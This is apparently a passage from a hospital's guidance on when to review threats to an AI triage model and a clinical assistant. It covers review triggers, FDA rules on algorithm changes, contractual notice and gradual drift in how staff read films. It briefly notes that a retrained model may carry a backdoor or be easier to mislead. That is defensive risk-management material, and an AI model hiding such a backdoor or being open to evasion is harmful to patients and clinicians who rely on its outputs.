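| The triage supplier sends a new model or changes how it delivers updates | Evasion tests, backdoors and who can replace the model |
| The assistant's vendor changes its terms or its model company | Who holds the notes and whether anyone trains on them |
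| Someone connects either system to another network or service | The map, and what each attacker can reach at the start |
| An incident occurs, or a defence fails a test | That threat, and any others that rely on the same defence |
| Much more capable AI tools become available to attackers | Any risk accepted because an attack needed rare skill |
| The hospital retires a product | Leftover servers, accounts and copies of data |

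A retrained model can contain a backdoor or be easier to mislead than the old one, even if the software's connections stay the same. A new model therefore deserves more attention than the FDA's guidance might suggest. The guidance lists a change to an algorithm, with no change to the software's structure or connections, among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity. That list is reasonable for its purpose, which is to help makers decide how much paperwork to submit.

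The hospital also can't rely on a new FDA application to alert it to changes in a device. A device's maker can agree with the FDA in advance on certain future changes. If the device has full premarket approval, the maker can then make those changes without filing the usual supplement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The hospital therefore needs the 30 days' notice in its contract.

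A fixed review date is still necessary because some changes happen too gradually for anyone to report. Radiologists might at first leave a few unflagged films until the next morning, and later most of them. The hospital's reason for accepting the risk of altered films would then no longer be true, even though nobody had changed the software or the policy. At each review, the hospital should check when films are actually being read.
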